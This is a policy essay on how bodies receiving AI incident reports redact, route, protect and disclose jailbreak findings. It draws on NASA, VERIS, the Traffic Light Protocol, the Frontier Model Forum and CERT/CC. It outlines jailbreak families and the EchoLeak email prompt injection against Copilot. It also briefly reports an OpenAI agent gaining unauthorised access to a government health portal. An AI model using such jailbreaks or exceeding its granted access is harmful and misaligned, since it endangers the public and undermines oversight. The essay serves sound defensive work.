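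Here is the tester's finding at four levels, with the details invented.

| Level | What the report would contain | Questions it can still answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | The full wording, the transcripts, and the versions of the models from A, B and C | Does it still work? Does A's block stop it? Is the biology right? |
| Family of technique | "Prompts that wrap a forbidden question in an innocent-looking chore got past the safeguards of A, B and C." | Are other developers' models open to prompts of this kind? |
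| Weakness exploited | "Some safeguards judge a request by its stated purpose and don't check what the answer contains." | What sort of safeguard is missing? Do other reports have the same cause? |
| Class of outcome | "Several developers' models answered biology questions they should have refused." | How often does this happen, and is it getting more common? |

B's engineers could use the family description to write fifty prompts of that kind and test their model with them. But if all fifty failed, they still wouldn't know whether the tester's prompt worked, so a developer whose model is affected needs the exact wording. For a developer that isn't on the tester's list, the family description is probably enough to start a search.

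The description of the weakness poses a different problem because the tester didn't write it. She knows what she typed and what came back, but not why the safeguards failed. Someone has to work that out from the prompt, the transcripts and whatever the developers will share, and the answer may be wrong. If a body redacts reports on arrival and gives its analysts only the redacted version, they can't write the third row of the table. NASA's staff avoid this by doing the analysis and the phone call while they still have the original report.

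A more general description is not always safer. A novice can use only the exact prompt, but a skilled jailbreaker could rebuild something like it from a description of its family, and might gain even more from a description of the underlying weakness, which applies to prompts nobody has tried yet. In Bostrom's terms, removing the prompt removes a data hazard but leaves an idea hazard. How much this matters depends on whether the idea is new. Since Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that combinations of public techniques still break leading models, many families are probably too well known to be worth hiding. Staff could check the published literature, name the family if it already appears there, and withhold a new one until the developers have a fix.

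Two fields can also be dangerous together even if each is harmless alone. An attacker can learn what to try from the family description, and which model to try it on from the field on the state of the fix, which shows that C has not replied. Staff who publish the family description should leave out either the developers' names or the state of the fix.

### What investigators need to find a cause

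Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give the most useful list for testing these versions. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

- System factors come from how the developer built the agent, such as its training data, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or its scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools.
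- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a vague task or a web page with malicious instructions hidden in it.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term carries no claim that the agent has a humanlike mind.

To tell these apart, investigators need three kinds of information. Activity logs record all of the agent's inputs and outputs, including its reasoning traces, which are the text a model writes while working through a problem. System documentation and access cover the model's version, settings and change history, and sometimes the model itself. Tool information covers which tools the agent could use and how it used them. Reasoning traces are among the few items relevant to all three groups of causes, though they don't always match how the model reached its answer.

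The tester used ordinary chat models without tools, so the tool items don't apply to her report. Here is how the four versions do on the rest.

| Investigators need | Exact prompt | Family | Weakness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | Yes | In outline | No | No |
| Model's answers | Yes | No | No | Subject only |
| Model versions and settings | Versions | Developers only | No | No |
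| Reasoning traces and safeguard logs | Held by A, B and C | No | No | No |
| System documentation and change logs | Held by A, B and C | No | No | No |

The full report is the most useful for finding causes, but it still lacks half of what investigators would want, because the tester never had that information. Redaction is therefore only one reason that causes stay unknown. A body that wants to find causes needs the right to ask developers for logs, or at least their willingness to cooperate.

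This test is unfair to the weakness version, which does badly in it, because the weakness is what an investigation produces. A reader who has it doesn't need most of the raw material, but does have to trust whoever did the investigation.

Ezell and colleagues propose that the incident report contain redacted logs, the exact model version, any settings that aren't sensitive and a basic description of the tools. The developer would keep the complete logs and change history and give them to investigators on request. This suits hazardous material fairly well, since the developer already has the dangerous logs and the receiving body doesn't become a second place they could be stolen from. But the logs may be deleted before investigators request them. In 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. Some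 approved business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. A body that takes two months to grade a report could find that the evidence is gone, so on the day a report arrives it should ask the developer to preserve the logs.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is an example of what gets lost when technical details are left out. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft patched the flaw, and the public advisories described the attack at roughly the level of a family of techniques. From those, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. These failures would probably need different fixes. Outsiders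 also can't judge whether Microsoft's patch fixes the underlying cause.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to make a longer list for security incidents that involve agents. It adds the agent's memory, the chain of people and agents that passed the task along, and the authentication tokens the agent used. Investigators want the tokens because they show whose permissions the agent was acting under. But anyone who read the report could use a token that still works. A label such as "token 3, issued to the finance account" would serve the investigator equally well and couldn't be used to gain access.

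### What counts give away, and what they hide

Statistics, such as those in the annual report that California's law requires, use the outcome version. For a system the size of ASRS, aggregation is mostly the safest way to publish, because with over 100,000 reports a year, most categories contain enough cases to hide any single one. But a body that receives AI incident reports may get only a few dozen serious ones a year, from a small number of companies. If its table shows one universal jailbreak in biology in the spring, and only one developer released a model that spring, readers can identify the developer from the count.

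The usual defence is to leave out small numbers, but a company can get around it by filing false reports. Suppose the body publishes a count only when a category has at least five reports. A company that wants to know whether a rival had a certain kind of incident can file four invented reports in that category. If the next table shows five, there was exactly one genuine report, and if the category stays blank, there were none. Pustozerova and colleagues warn about attacks that combine crafted reports with public totals to learn about a competitor's incident.

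Adding a small random number to each count makes the trick much harder. The standard form of this method, called differential privacy, often draws the number from a distribution with a standard deviation of √2/ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 1, that is about 1.4. A count of 300 would still come out near 300, but a count of 1 could easily come out as 0 or 3. So the method works best for common incidents, and the noise hides the rare ones, which in AI may be the worst.

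Records can also become more dangerous as they pile up. A record that gives only a family of technique, a developer and whether the attempt succeeded is not much help to anyone, but a few hundred of them would show which families work best against which developer's models. NASA lets anyone download up to 10,000 ASRS records at a time, which helps researchers. If an AI body copied that feature, it would help attackers too. The body would do better to publish separate tables of technique families and developers, with no way to link them.

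The pieces can come from different publishers. In the Fable 5 dispute, the technique and its source came out separately. Before staff release a redacted version, they should compare it with what the developers, the reporter and the press have already published, though they can't do much about what others publish afterwards.

Too much redaction has costs as well, and NASA has paid them. Its National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service surveyed airline pilots in the early 2000s and promised them confidentiality. NASA refused a freedom-of-information request for the results, and after the refusal drew publicity it released redacted data in 2007 and 2008. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) found that the redaction had seriously damaged the data:

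- NASA gave only the year of each survey response, so nobody could see seasonal patterns, such as more bird strikes in summer. Pilots were also recalling the previous 30 to 90 days. With a 60-day recall period, about a sixth of the events reported in one year could have happened the year before.
- In the first release, it replaced unusually high counts with the next highest value, which made events look rarer than the pilots had reported.
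- In the second release, it put each type of event in a separate file and shuffled the ID numbers, so analysts couldn't see whether a single pilot had given implausible answers to many questions.

The committee thought NASA could easily have released some more tables without endangering confidentiality. It concluded that NASA had not planned for publication and appeared to have rushed the redaction afterwards, without fully considering how people would use the data. An AI body could avoid this by deciding, before the first report arrives, which questions people should be able to answer with its public data. Otherwise, staff will decide under pressure, after a journalist or legislator has asked for the files.

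Broad categories can omit what engineers need to learn from an incident, even when nothing has been redacted. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same self-driving car. In one, the vehicle ahead braked unexpectedly, and in the other, the car misread a stop sign. A classification that doesn't record context might list both as collisions with similar injuries, and an engineer couldn't fix either problem from that information.

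### Coded fields and the VERIS scheme

Computer security already has a scheme for recording incidents without describing them in full. The telecoms company Verizon maintains it under the name Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS). *Mapping Methodology*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre that works on shared defences against hackers, lists VERIS's four main axes as actors (who did it), actions (what they did), assets (what they did it to) and attributes (how the asset was affected). For each axis, the person filing the record picks from a fixed list of values. Queensland's state government uses parts of VERIS to track trends in its own incidents, according to its *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* (2024).

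Fixed lists work well for hazardous material because nobody can paste a jailbreak into a menu, and their entries are easy to count. But VERIS would not fit the tester's report very well. The actor would be an outside researcher, the action a bypass of safeguards and the assets three models. The attribute is harder to choose. Queensland counts something as a confirmed incident when it compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and the tester didn't steal, alter or shut down anything. The danger is to people outside the system, who might be harmed if someone used the answers. An AI version of VERIS would need a fifth axis for what the model disclosed or did, with values such as "weapons information".

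The scheme also leaves out how an attack worked. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense argues that reports without the "when" and "how" don't give others enough information to protect themselves. In 2021 it linked VERIS to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, so that a coded record can refer to a known technique. A receiving body could do the same for jailbreaks, coding a known family by its entry in a public catalogue and a new one as "unlisted" until the fixes are in place. The scheme also omits the order of events, which is important for agents because their failures often build up over many steps. Verizon is considering adding it in version 2.0.

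A coded record can also be valid and nearly empty. The shortest one in the beginner's guide to VERIS has "Unknown" for all four axes. A company required to file could use such a record to avoid explaining an incident, so an AI scheme should limit which fields can stay unknown and for how long.

Pustozerova and colleagues suggest combining coded fields with fuller records by varying the detail according to whether a report is for the public, for reproducing the incident or for a court case. Standardised reports would contain no narrative text, and each category would be broad enough to cover a good number of reports. They recognise that categories must also be fine enough to show real differences, and that a rare combination of values can identify a case even when each value is common. They make this suggestion only briefly and do not specify which fields belong to which purpose.

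For the tester's report, the public record could be the outcome version in coded form, plus the family if it is already well known. The version for reproducing the jailbreak would need the exact prompt, the model versions and the settings, but not her name. A court might need her name and the date, because somebody would have to testify, but it might not need the full transcripts. A single scale from less to more detail doesn't work because each purpose needs a different selection of fields.

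Removing all narrative text seems a mistake, though. NASA values its narratives because they contain details that no one thought to ask for on a form, and AI incidents are newer and stranger than aviation ones. A better rule would be to keep the reporter's own words out of wide circulation, since any stray prompt or password would be in them, and have an analyst write a short new account at the chosen level of detail. This takes staff time, so it would have to be limited to selected reports, as it is at NASA.

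### Proving later what was withheld

Readers of a redacted report have to trust that the full one exists and that nobody has altered it. Pustozerova and colleagues want reports to be tamper-resistant or at least tamper-evident, and a cryptographic hash is an easy way to make tampering evident. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, 64 characters long in the common SHA-256 format. Changing one comma produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string, or to work backwards from the string to an unknown file. If a body publishes the string today and the file in five years, anyone can run the function on the file and check that the result matches.

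The tester's report has six fields, and the body may want to release them at different times. It can do this by hashing each field separately. For field number *i*, staff compute

cᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ mᵢ)

where H is the hash function, mᵢ is the text of the field, rᵢ is a long random number that staff generate and keep secret, and ‖ means that one is joined to the other. They then hash the six results together:

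R = H(c₁ ‖ c₂ ‖ c₃ ‖ c₄ ‖ c₅ ‖ c₆)

At first, the body publishes only R. To release the second field, the list of affected models, it publishes m₂, r₂ and the other five values of c. A reader computes c₂ from m₂ and r₂, computes R from all six values of c, and checks that it matches the R published earlier. The prompt and the tester's name stay hidden.

Without the random numbers, a reader could hash the name of every well-known jailbreak tester and see which one matched the reporter field. They could check a short prompt they suspected was already circulating online the same way. Putting a long random number in front of the text before hashing it creates too many possibilities to try.

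A matching hash proves that the body had this exact text when it published R, but not that the text was true, and it can't force the body to release anything. It also doesn't help if the body never hashed the report, and a body that wanted to suppress a report would skip that step. A receipt would guard against this: when the tester files, the body gives her R and the random numbers, much as NASA returns a stamped ID strip. If she keeps her own copy of the report, she can later show that the body had it and when. Publishing a separate string for every report would reveal how many reports came in and on which days, so staff may prefer to hash a month's reports together and publish a single value.

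NASA's practice of destroying the originals is hard to combine with this approach, because a hash is useless without the file. The body would have to store most of the tester's report securely. It would most like to destroy the transcripts, and could do so once a specialist has written an assessment and the developers have finished with them. The hash would stay on record, so if the tester or a developer produced a copy years later, anyone with the right random number could check whether it was genuine.

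## Who should see the full report?

Redacted copies can go to many people, but somebody has to work from the full report, and every extra reader adds some risk of a leak. Suppose each reader has a 1% chance per year of leaking the file, through carelessness, malice or a stolen laptop, and that these chances are independent. The probability of at least one leak among *n* readers is then

1 − 0.99ⁿ

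If each reader had an independent 1% chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with 5 readers, 40% with 50 and over 99% with 500. The 1% is invented, and real leaks aren't independent, because colleagues share habits and often a server. Still, as more people see the report, the risk of a leak grows and the benefit of adding another reader shrinks. The first few readers can include the engineers who will block the jailbreak, while the five-hundredth can probably do nothing about it.

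### Need-to-know as a working procedure

Need-to-know is the rule that people see a detail only if their task requires it, regardless of seniority. For example, the head of a receiving body may have to decide whether to call a minister about a jailbreak, but doesn't need to read the prompt to do so. Tiered access applies the same rule to groups by assigning each one a level of redaction.

The rule only works if somebody is in charge of each report. A body could have its duty officer put every new report under the strictest handling until someone grades it. One named person would then be responsible for the report's label and its list of readers. Anyone who wanted to see more would ask that person and say what task they needed it for. For the most dangerous fields in a report, such as transcripts about weapons, a second person would also have to agree.

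Readers should open the full report on the body's own system, which can record who opened which field, when and for what task. The body can't track this for copies it emails. Somebody also has to check the records for staff who open reports unrelated to their work or open many in one sitting.

Access should expire by default, so that nobody has to remember to withdraw it. For example, an engineer at a developer might lose access once the block has passed its tests. Expiry works fairly well for long transcripts but badly for a jailbreak prompt, which may be short enough to memorise or photograph. The body could also make each reader's copy slightly different, so that it can trace a leaked one. It should make these changes in the covering text, because changing a few words of the prompt might stop it working.

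### The Traffic Light Protocol

People who respond to computer security incidents already have a shared set of labels for how far a recipient may pass something on. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of such teams, released version 2.0 in August 2022. These are the meanings in FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*:

| Label | Whom a recipient may share it with | When a source may use it |
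|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody. At a meeting, only those present may know it | Nobody can act on it effectively without significant risk to the privacy, reputation or operations of the organisations involved |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need it to protect themselves or prevent further harm | Acting on it takes support from others, but sharing it beyond the organisations involved puts privacy, reputation or operations at risk |
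| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation only, on the same need-to-know basis | As for AMBER, when the source wants to exclude clients |
| TLP:GREEN | Peers and partner organisations in the recipient's community, but not through public channels | It would make the wider community more aware |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | It carries minimal or no foreseeable risk of misuse |

FIRST's Traffic Light Protocol has four labels, with AMBER+STRICT as a variant of AMBER. "Clients" are those who receive cybersecurity services from an organisation. If the source doesn't define the "community", GREEN allows sharing with everyone in cyber defence, which is far too many people for details of a new family of jailbreaks.

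The source of a report chooses its label and has to make sure that recipients understand it. A recipient needs the source's explicit permission to share the report more widely than the label allows. If the tester who found the pattern that works on three developers' models marked her report RED, the receiving body would need her permission to pass it even to the developers who need to fix their models. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) suggests three ways to get permission: the source can add a note naming further recipients, the two sides can make a standing agreement, or the recipient can ask each time. A receiving body could put a standing agreement in its reporting form, so that the tester consents when she files.

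CISA also says that an agency passing AMBER information to a client should re-mark it AMBER+STRICT, because the client might otherwise pass it on to its own clients. Under CISA's guidance, a recipient may use AMBER+STRICT information to protect another organisation without showing it to them. This would suit jailbreaks well, because a developer could run a jailbreak prompt against a customer's adapted version of its model and tell the customer only whether the safeguards held.

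AMBER+STRICT, with a note limiting sharing to one team, is probably a better label for a working jailbreak prompt than RED. An engineer who received the prompt under RED could not show it to the colleague who trains the classifier, unless that colleague had received it too. FIRST allows sources to add restrictions in such notes, and recipients must follow them.

A Traffic Light Protocol label doesn't stop anyone from forwarding an email, and the source may never find out. CISA notes that the protocol is not legally binding, and FIRST did not design it to cover encryption or the handling of documents. About the only penalty for ignoring a label is that the source may stop sharing. FIRST also doesn't intend the labels to affect freedom-of-information laws, so a government agency can't refuse a request just because a document is marked RED.

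Two of the protocol's rules would need changing for AI reports. CISA tells people in a spoken discussion to assume that information is CLEAR if the speaker gives no label, which is a dangerous default for a phone call about a jailbreak. A receiving body should tell participants to treat unlabelled information as restricted. The tests for RED and AMBER are based on risks to the organisations involved. An AI's answer about weapons that names nobody may not threaten anyone's privacy, reputation or operations, so an AI version of the protocol should also test for danger to the public.

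### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The most developed arrangement for sharing hazardous material between AI companies is the one that the Frontier Model Forum announced on 28 March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* restricts sharing to its members, which are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That leaves out SpaceXAI, Mistral and every Chinese developer. The agreement is voluntary and covers three categories of information:

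- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from).
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who the attackers may be and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern, which could cause large-scale harm, such as help with CBRN weapons, offensive cyber attacks or a model's ability to act autonomously.

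In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum listed nine purposes for which recipients may use the information they receive. They may use it to improve safeguards against known attacks, detect threats, monitor for misuse or unauthorised access, and find and fix vulnerabilities in their own systems. They may also use it to plan their response to incidents, design safety evaluations, do safety research and write internal safety policies. Finally, they may use it to develop models safely, which includes generating synthetic training data to close known safety gaps.

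That last purpose seems the hardest to police. Examples that teach a model to refuse weapons questions have to include those questions, so the hazardous material gets copied into another company's training data. Information about capabilities of concern raises a related problem, because a company that learns what a rival's model can do will still know it when planning its own next model. The Forum has described the permitted uses but not how anyone would detect a breach or what would happen to the company responsible.

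Safety and business interests also overlap somewhat. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, said they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese-linked industrial espionage, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD. Part of the worry is distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told Congress that distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. That is a fair point, but the companies also lose money to distillation and would want to stop it anyway.

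The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that members had used the agreement to share security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and safety protocols. A repository is presumably a collection, which would make it much more valuable to an attacker than a single prompt. The Forum also used the material to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which have both innocent and harmful uses. It wants to share tools that are too hazardous to publish, which would help companies that can't build their own.

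Almost nothing is public about volume or results. The Forum hasn't said how many jailbreaks its members exchanged, which companies contributed, how long a warning took to arrive or whether anything leaked. In May it called the first year's results promising and said they had led to concrete improvements, but gave no example. It promised further updates in the coming months. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists documents up to 31 July 2026 and has nothing newer on the subject. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, but a yearly total or the median time between a warning and a fix would be of little use to an attacker.

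The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and to build further channels that include governments. For now, the tester couldn't use the agreement herself, and her report would reach the Forum only if A or B were a member and chose to pass it on. The Forum told a workshop in May that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

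### Governments, evaluators, smaller developers and academics

Meserole urged Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones. Many developers already share information voluntarily with the US government, one company at a time, and he thinks building on those relationships would be faster. He may be right about speed, but a pattern that works on three companies' models is hard to spot unless officials compare what each company tells them. He also asked for guidance on when agencies might have to make public what companies give them voluntarily, which TLP labels don't settle.

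The US government was still deciding in late 2026 who should receive such reports. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, put defence official Emil Michael in charge of designing a process for labs to flag incidents. Michael reported progress on national standards on 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies meanwhile decide how, when and what to report.

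An earlier paper, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), makes the fullest proposal for a wider group of recipients. It sorts what developers know into three categories and chooses the recipients for each. Details of development and deployment, such as a model's architecture and training data, would go only to governments. Information about risks and harms, and about safeguards, would also go to other developers and independent experts.

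Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient should be able to keep secrets, understand the material, act on it and stay impartial. Few agencies would meet all four tests today. On capacity, *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, puts the annual budget of the main US testing centre at $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Kolt and colleagues suggest that different agencies could take different subjects, with biology reports going to biosecurity specialists, for example. A developer could also tell some agencies about a dangerous capability and not others.

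This scheme protects trade secrets better than it contains hazards. Only governments would see a model's architecture, which is valuable to competitors but of little use to terrorists. Yet every participating developer and expert would see the results of tests on whether a model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Kolt and colleagues do warn about information hazards, including misuse by the intended recipients, and they want experts to have very good security. But they choose recipients by the kind of information, without considering what each recipient would do with it. Three of the ten authors worked at Google DeepMind or did the work there, which may help explain the care over trade secrets.

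Under their reciprocity rule for developers, only companies that contribute information receive any. This is a good way to stop free-riding on general lessons, but it would be a bad rule for warnings. Developer C in the tester's case has contributed nothing and hasn't replied, but its model is open to the jailbreak, and withholding the prompt from C endangers the people C's users might harm. A body should send developers any findings about their own models, whether or not they have joined any sharing scheme.

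Smaller developers are a harder case. They may have few findings to trade and weaker security, and many adapt models that other companies built. GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU's rules don't require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry, and recommends that reporting regimes ensure this happens. A receiving body could share lessons without releasing prompts. It could test a small company's model itself and send back the result, with advice on the type of safeguard that is missing, though this would take staff time.

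Outside evaluators, who test models for companies or governments, need the exact wording but rarely the transcripts. Academics who study why jailbreaks work mostly need many examples, and old ones are often enough, so their access can wait until the developers have fixed the flaws.

### Managed access in biology

Biologists have long shared sensitive data with only some researchers. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs dbGaP, a database that links people's genes to their health. Anyone can read the study summaries. To get the individual records, a researcher applies with the backing of an official at her institution, and an NIH committee checks that the project fits what the participants agreed to. Approval lasts a year, after which she must renew it or close the project and destroy the data.

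An AI incident-reporting body could copy most of this process for academics. Requiring the institution to sign gives it something to lose, and yearly expiry ends access without a dispute. But NIH's committee checks whether the research matches participants' consent, because it is protecting their privacy. A body holding jailbreaks would instead have to judge whether the applicant, or someone in her laboratory, might misuse them.

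The closest attempt at managed access to dangerous findings was never put into practice. In December 2011 a US advisory board recommended that two journals leave out key details from papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals. The government was to devise a way to give the missing details to scientists with a legitimate need. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that the complexity of national and international laws made it too difficult to set up such a system quickly. In March the board reversed its advice on publication, and both papers came out in full that year. An AI receiving body should therefore build its access system before it needs one, because during a dispute its only options may be to publish everything or share nothing.

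### Routing the tester's report

Here is one way to route the tester's report. The deadlines are suggestions and run from the moment the report arrives.

| Recipient | Version received | Reason | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving body's duty officer | Full report | Label it and assign it | Same day |
| Body's own testers | Prompt and models affected, without her name | Check where the pattern works | 24 hours |
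| Biology specialist | Transcripts only | Judge whether the answers are right and useful | 2 working days |
| Developer C | A warning without the prompt, then the prompt and C's own transcripts once a security contact replies | Nobody appears to be fixing C's model | Warning the same day |
| Developer B | Prompt and B's own transcripts | B's block is still in testing | 24 hours |
| Developer A | Prompt, A's own transcripts and any variant that beats its block | Confirm that the block holds | 3 working days |
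| Government testing body | Prompt, models affected and state of each fix | Test models across the industry and put pressure on C | 24 hours |
| Other large developers | Family of technique, without the names of A, B and C | Check their own models | 3 working days |
| Smaller developers | Result of a test the body runs for them | Find out whether they are exposed | 2 weeks |
| Academics | Description of the weakness, and the prompt on application | Study the cause | After the fixes |
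| Public | Coded entry giving the class of outcome | Show how often this happens | Next scheduled statistics |

The government testers get the prompt because they will run it. They may also hold security clearances, but a clearance only shows that someone can be trusted with secrets.

Each developer gets only its own transcripts and doesn't learn how the others are responding. A doesn't need to know that C hasn't replied, and A's staff might mention it to a shared customer. The rows can change as results come in. If the body's testers find that a fourth company's model fails too, that company moves up to B's row and gets the exact wording. If the specialist finds that the biology is wrong, the transcripts no longer need such strict handling.

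C is the difficult case, because the receiving body has to send dangerous material to a company that doesn't respond. A 2026 case shows how badly a warning can be delivered. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health statistics portal in June. OpenAI identified the incident in August and told the government on 10 September, by email to a public mailbox. If the receiving body sent a jailbreak that way, anyone who handled the mailbox could read it. Before the first report arrives, the body should have a named security contact and an encrypted channel at every major developer, and it should test them occasionally. If C ignored the warning for a day, staff could try a second contact, and after three days its chief executive.

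OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that some governments want a deep analysis before they hear of an incident, while others want to know immediately. The body can satisfy both by sending a short warning immediately and the analysis later. This also answers the Forum's objection that short deadlines produce unreliable reports when the root cause is expected to be known already.

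The table omits the tester because she already has everything. She should get a receipt and be told about the fixes. TLP labels restrict recipients, not sources, so the body can't use one to stop her from publishing.

### The archive as a target

After this routing, at least six organisations or individuals outside the tester's firm have the prompt or some of the transcripts. Of these, the receiving body is the most attractive target because its archive also contains everyone else's reports.

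CISA lost control of such an archive in January 2024. Its Chemical Security Assessment Tool held reports that American chemical facilities had to file under an anti-terrorism programme. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* dates the intrusion to 23–26 January. The intruder broke into a remote-access device made by Ivanti, installed a tool for running commands on it and used that tool several times over two days. On 19 January, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in these devices, and it says it had followed the order itself.

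The system contained several kinds of record:

- Surveys of which dangerous chemicals a site had, how much and in what containers.
- Assessments of each high-risk site's vulnerabilities, which could include where its security features were.
- Security plans, which could list fences, locks, alarms and cyber defences.
- Personal details of 506,191 people whom employers had submitted for terrorism vetting.

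An attacker with all of these might have known which site to choose and how to get in. CISA found no evidence that anyone took data. But the Department of Homeland Security told Congress, in a notice attached to Grassley (2025), that CISA could not rule out theft "with a high degree of confidence" because the system was antiquated and its records of activity were too limited. CISA had encrypted the personal data, but investigators found copies of the keys stored in the same environment. CISA said that the intruder could not have seen the keys.

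The programme stopped vetting people in July 2023, but their details were still on the system six months later. CISA had never collected their addresses, so it had to ask the facilities to pass on the warning. It held its first briefing for facilities on 24 June, five months after the break-in. A receiving body could reduce this risk by deleting transcripts promptly and keeping the rest on a machine with no internet connection.

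A breach at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, resembles a theft of jailbreak reports more closely. Mozilla announced in September 2015 that an attacker had got into the private part of its bug tracker with a password that a privileged user had reused on another website. The attacker saw 185 private entries, 53 of which described severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of those when the attacker read them. The other ten were still open, one of them for another 335 days, and Mozilla believed the attacker had used one to collect private data from Firefox users who visited a Russian news site. Afterwards Mozilla required a second form of login for privileged users, cut their number and limited what each could see.

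The fixes had made those 43 records nearly worthless. No such fix exists for answers about weapons in an AI archive, so stealing them ten years after the incident could do about as much harm as stealing them the next day.

Microsoft had a similar breach in 2013 and did not disclose it, so other companies could not take precautions. Reuters reported in October 2017, citing five former employees, that hackers had got into the company's internal database of unfixed flaws. Microsoft studied later attacks on other organisations and concluded that the attackers could have learned of the flaws elsewhere, though one former employee doubted that the study was thorough. An AI receiving body should promise in advance to warn every developer with an unfixed entry if its archive leaks. It should keep the list of those developers outside the archive, because an intruder may lock or wipe the archive itself.

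## How long should a reported jailbreak stay secret?

Software security has an established method, coordinated disclosure, but no single answer. The finder of a flaw tells the affected companies first and the public later, on an agreed schedule. The secret period in between is called the embargo. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has brokered such arrangements since 1988, and its default embargo is 45 days. It has handled several jailbreaks the same way, and those cases show how well the method suits AI.

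### How CERT/CC runs a case

A typical case at CERT/CC goes like this:

1. A researcher files a report, ideally after trying the vendor (the company that makes the product) herself. CERT/CC usually replies within 24 to 48 hours.
2. Analysts check the claim and decide whether to take the case. They may turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or they lack time.
3. They contact the vendor and plan a publication date, typically 45 days after their first attempt at contact.
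4. The vendor develops a patch, with CERT/CC's help if necessary. They also alert "downstream" vendors, which build the flawed product into their own, and try to get the patch to them privately.
5. One or two weeks before publication, the vendor and the researcher receive a draft to comment on.
6. CERT/CC publishes an advisory, called a Vulnerability Note, and the vendor and the researcher often publish their own.

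If the vendor never replies, CERT/CC tries to warn the downstream vendors, sends a reminder and then publishes anyway, so a vendor can't keep a flaw secret by ignoring the report.

Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, staff will probably publish sooner than usual if a threat is especially serious or attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. The researcher can also publish whenever she likes, because CERT/CC regards her as the owner of the information, but it warns her to check first whether she has signed a non-disclosure agreement.

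CERT/CC announced the 45-day rule in October 2000, and it applied whether or not a patch was ready (Menke, 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*). Some people thought the wait too long, and Government Technology quoted a critic who said that keeping quiet for 45 days "just plays into the hands of the bad guys". CERT/CC replies that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet, and that a shorter deadline wouldn't help. It also rejects waiting indefinitely for a fix because, in its experience, researchers who see no prospect of responsible publication often publish by themselves to force the vendor to act.

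Research supports this compromise only in outline. According to HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, earlier studies found that neither immediate full disclosure nor complete secrecy is best for society. The security company VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 120 days with no extensions, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw. A receiving body should not copy either the 45-day or the 120-day limit for jailbreaks without considering what the delay is for.

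### What happened when CERT/CC published jailbreaks

In November 2024 the researcher Dave Kuszmar found a jailbreak for ChatGPT-4o. SC Media, citing the news site BleepingComputer, wrote that he turned to CERT/CC after failing to reach OpenAI directly. CERT/CC reproduced the jailbreak and notified OpenAI on 16 December. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) came out 45 days later, on 30 January, and by then OpenAI had mitigated the problem. CERT/CC clearly helped, since Kuszmar had been unable to reach OpenAI himself. We can't tell from one case whether the deadline made OpenAI work faster.

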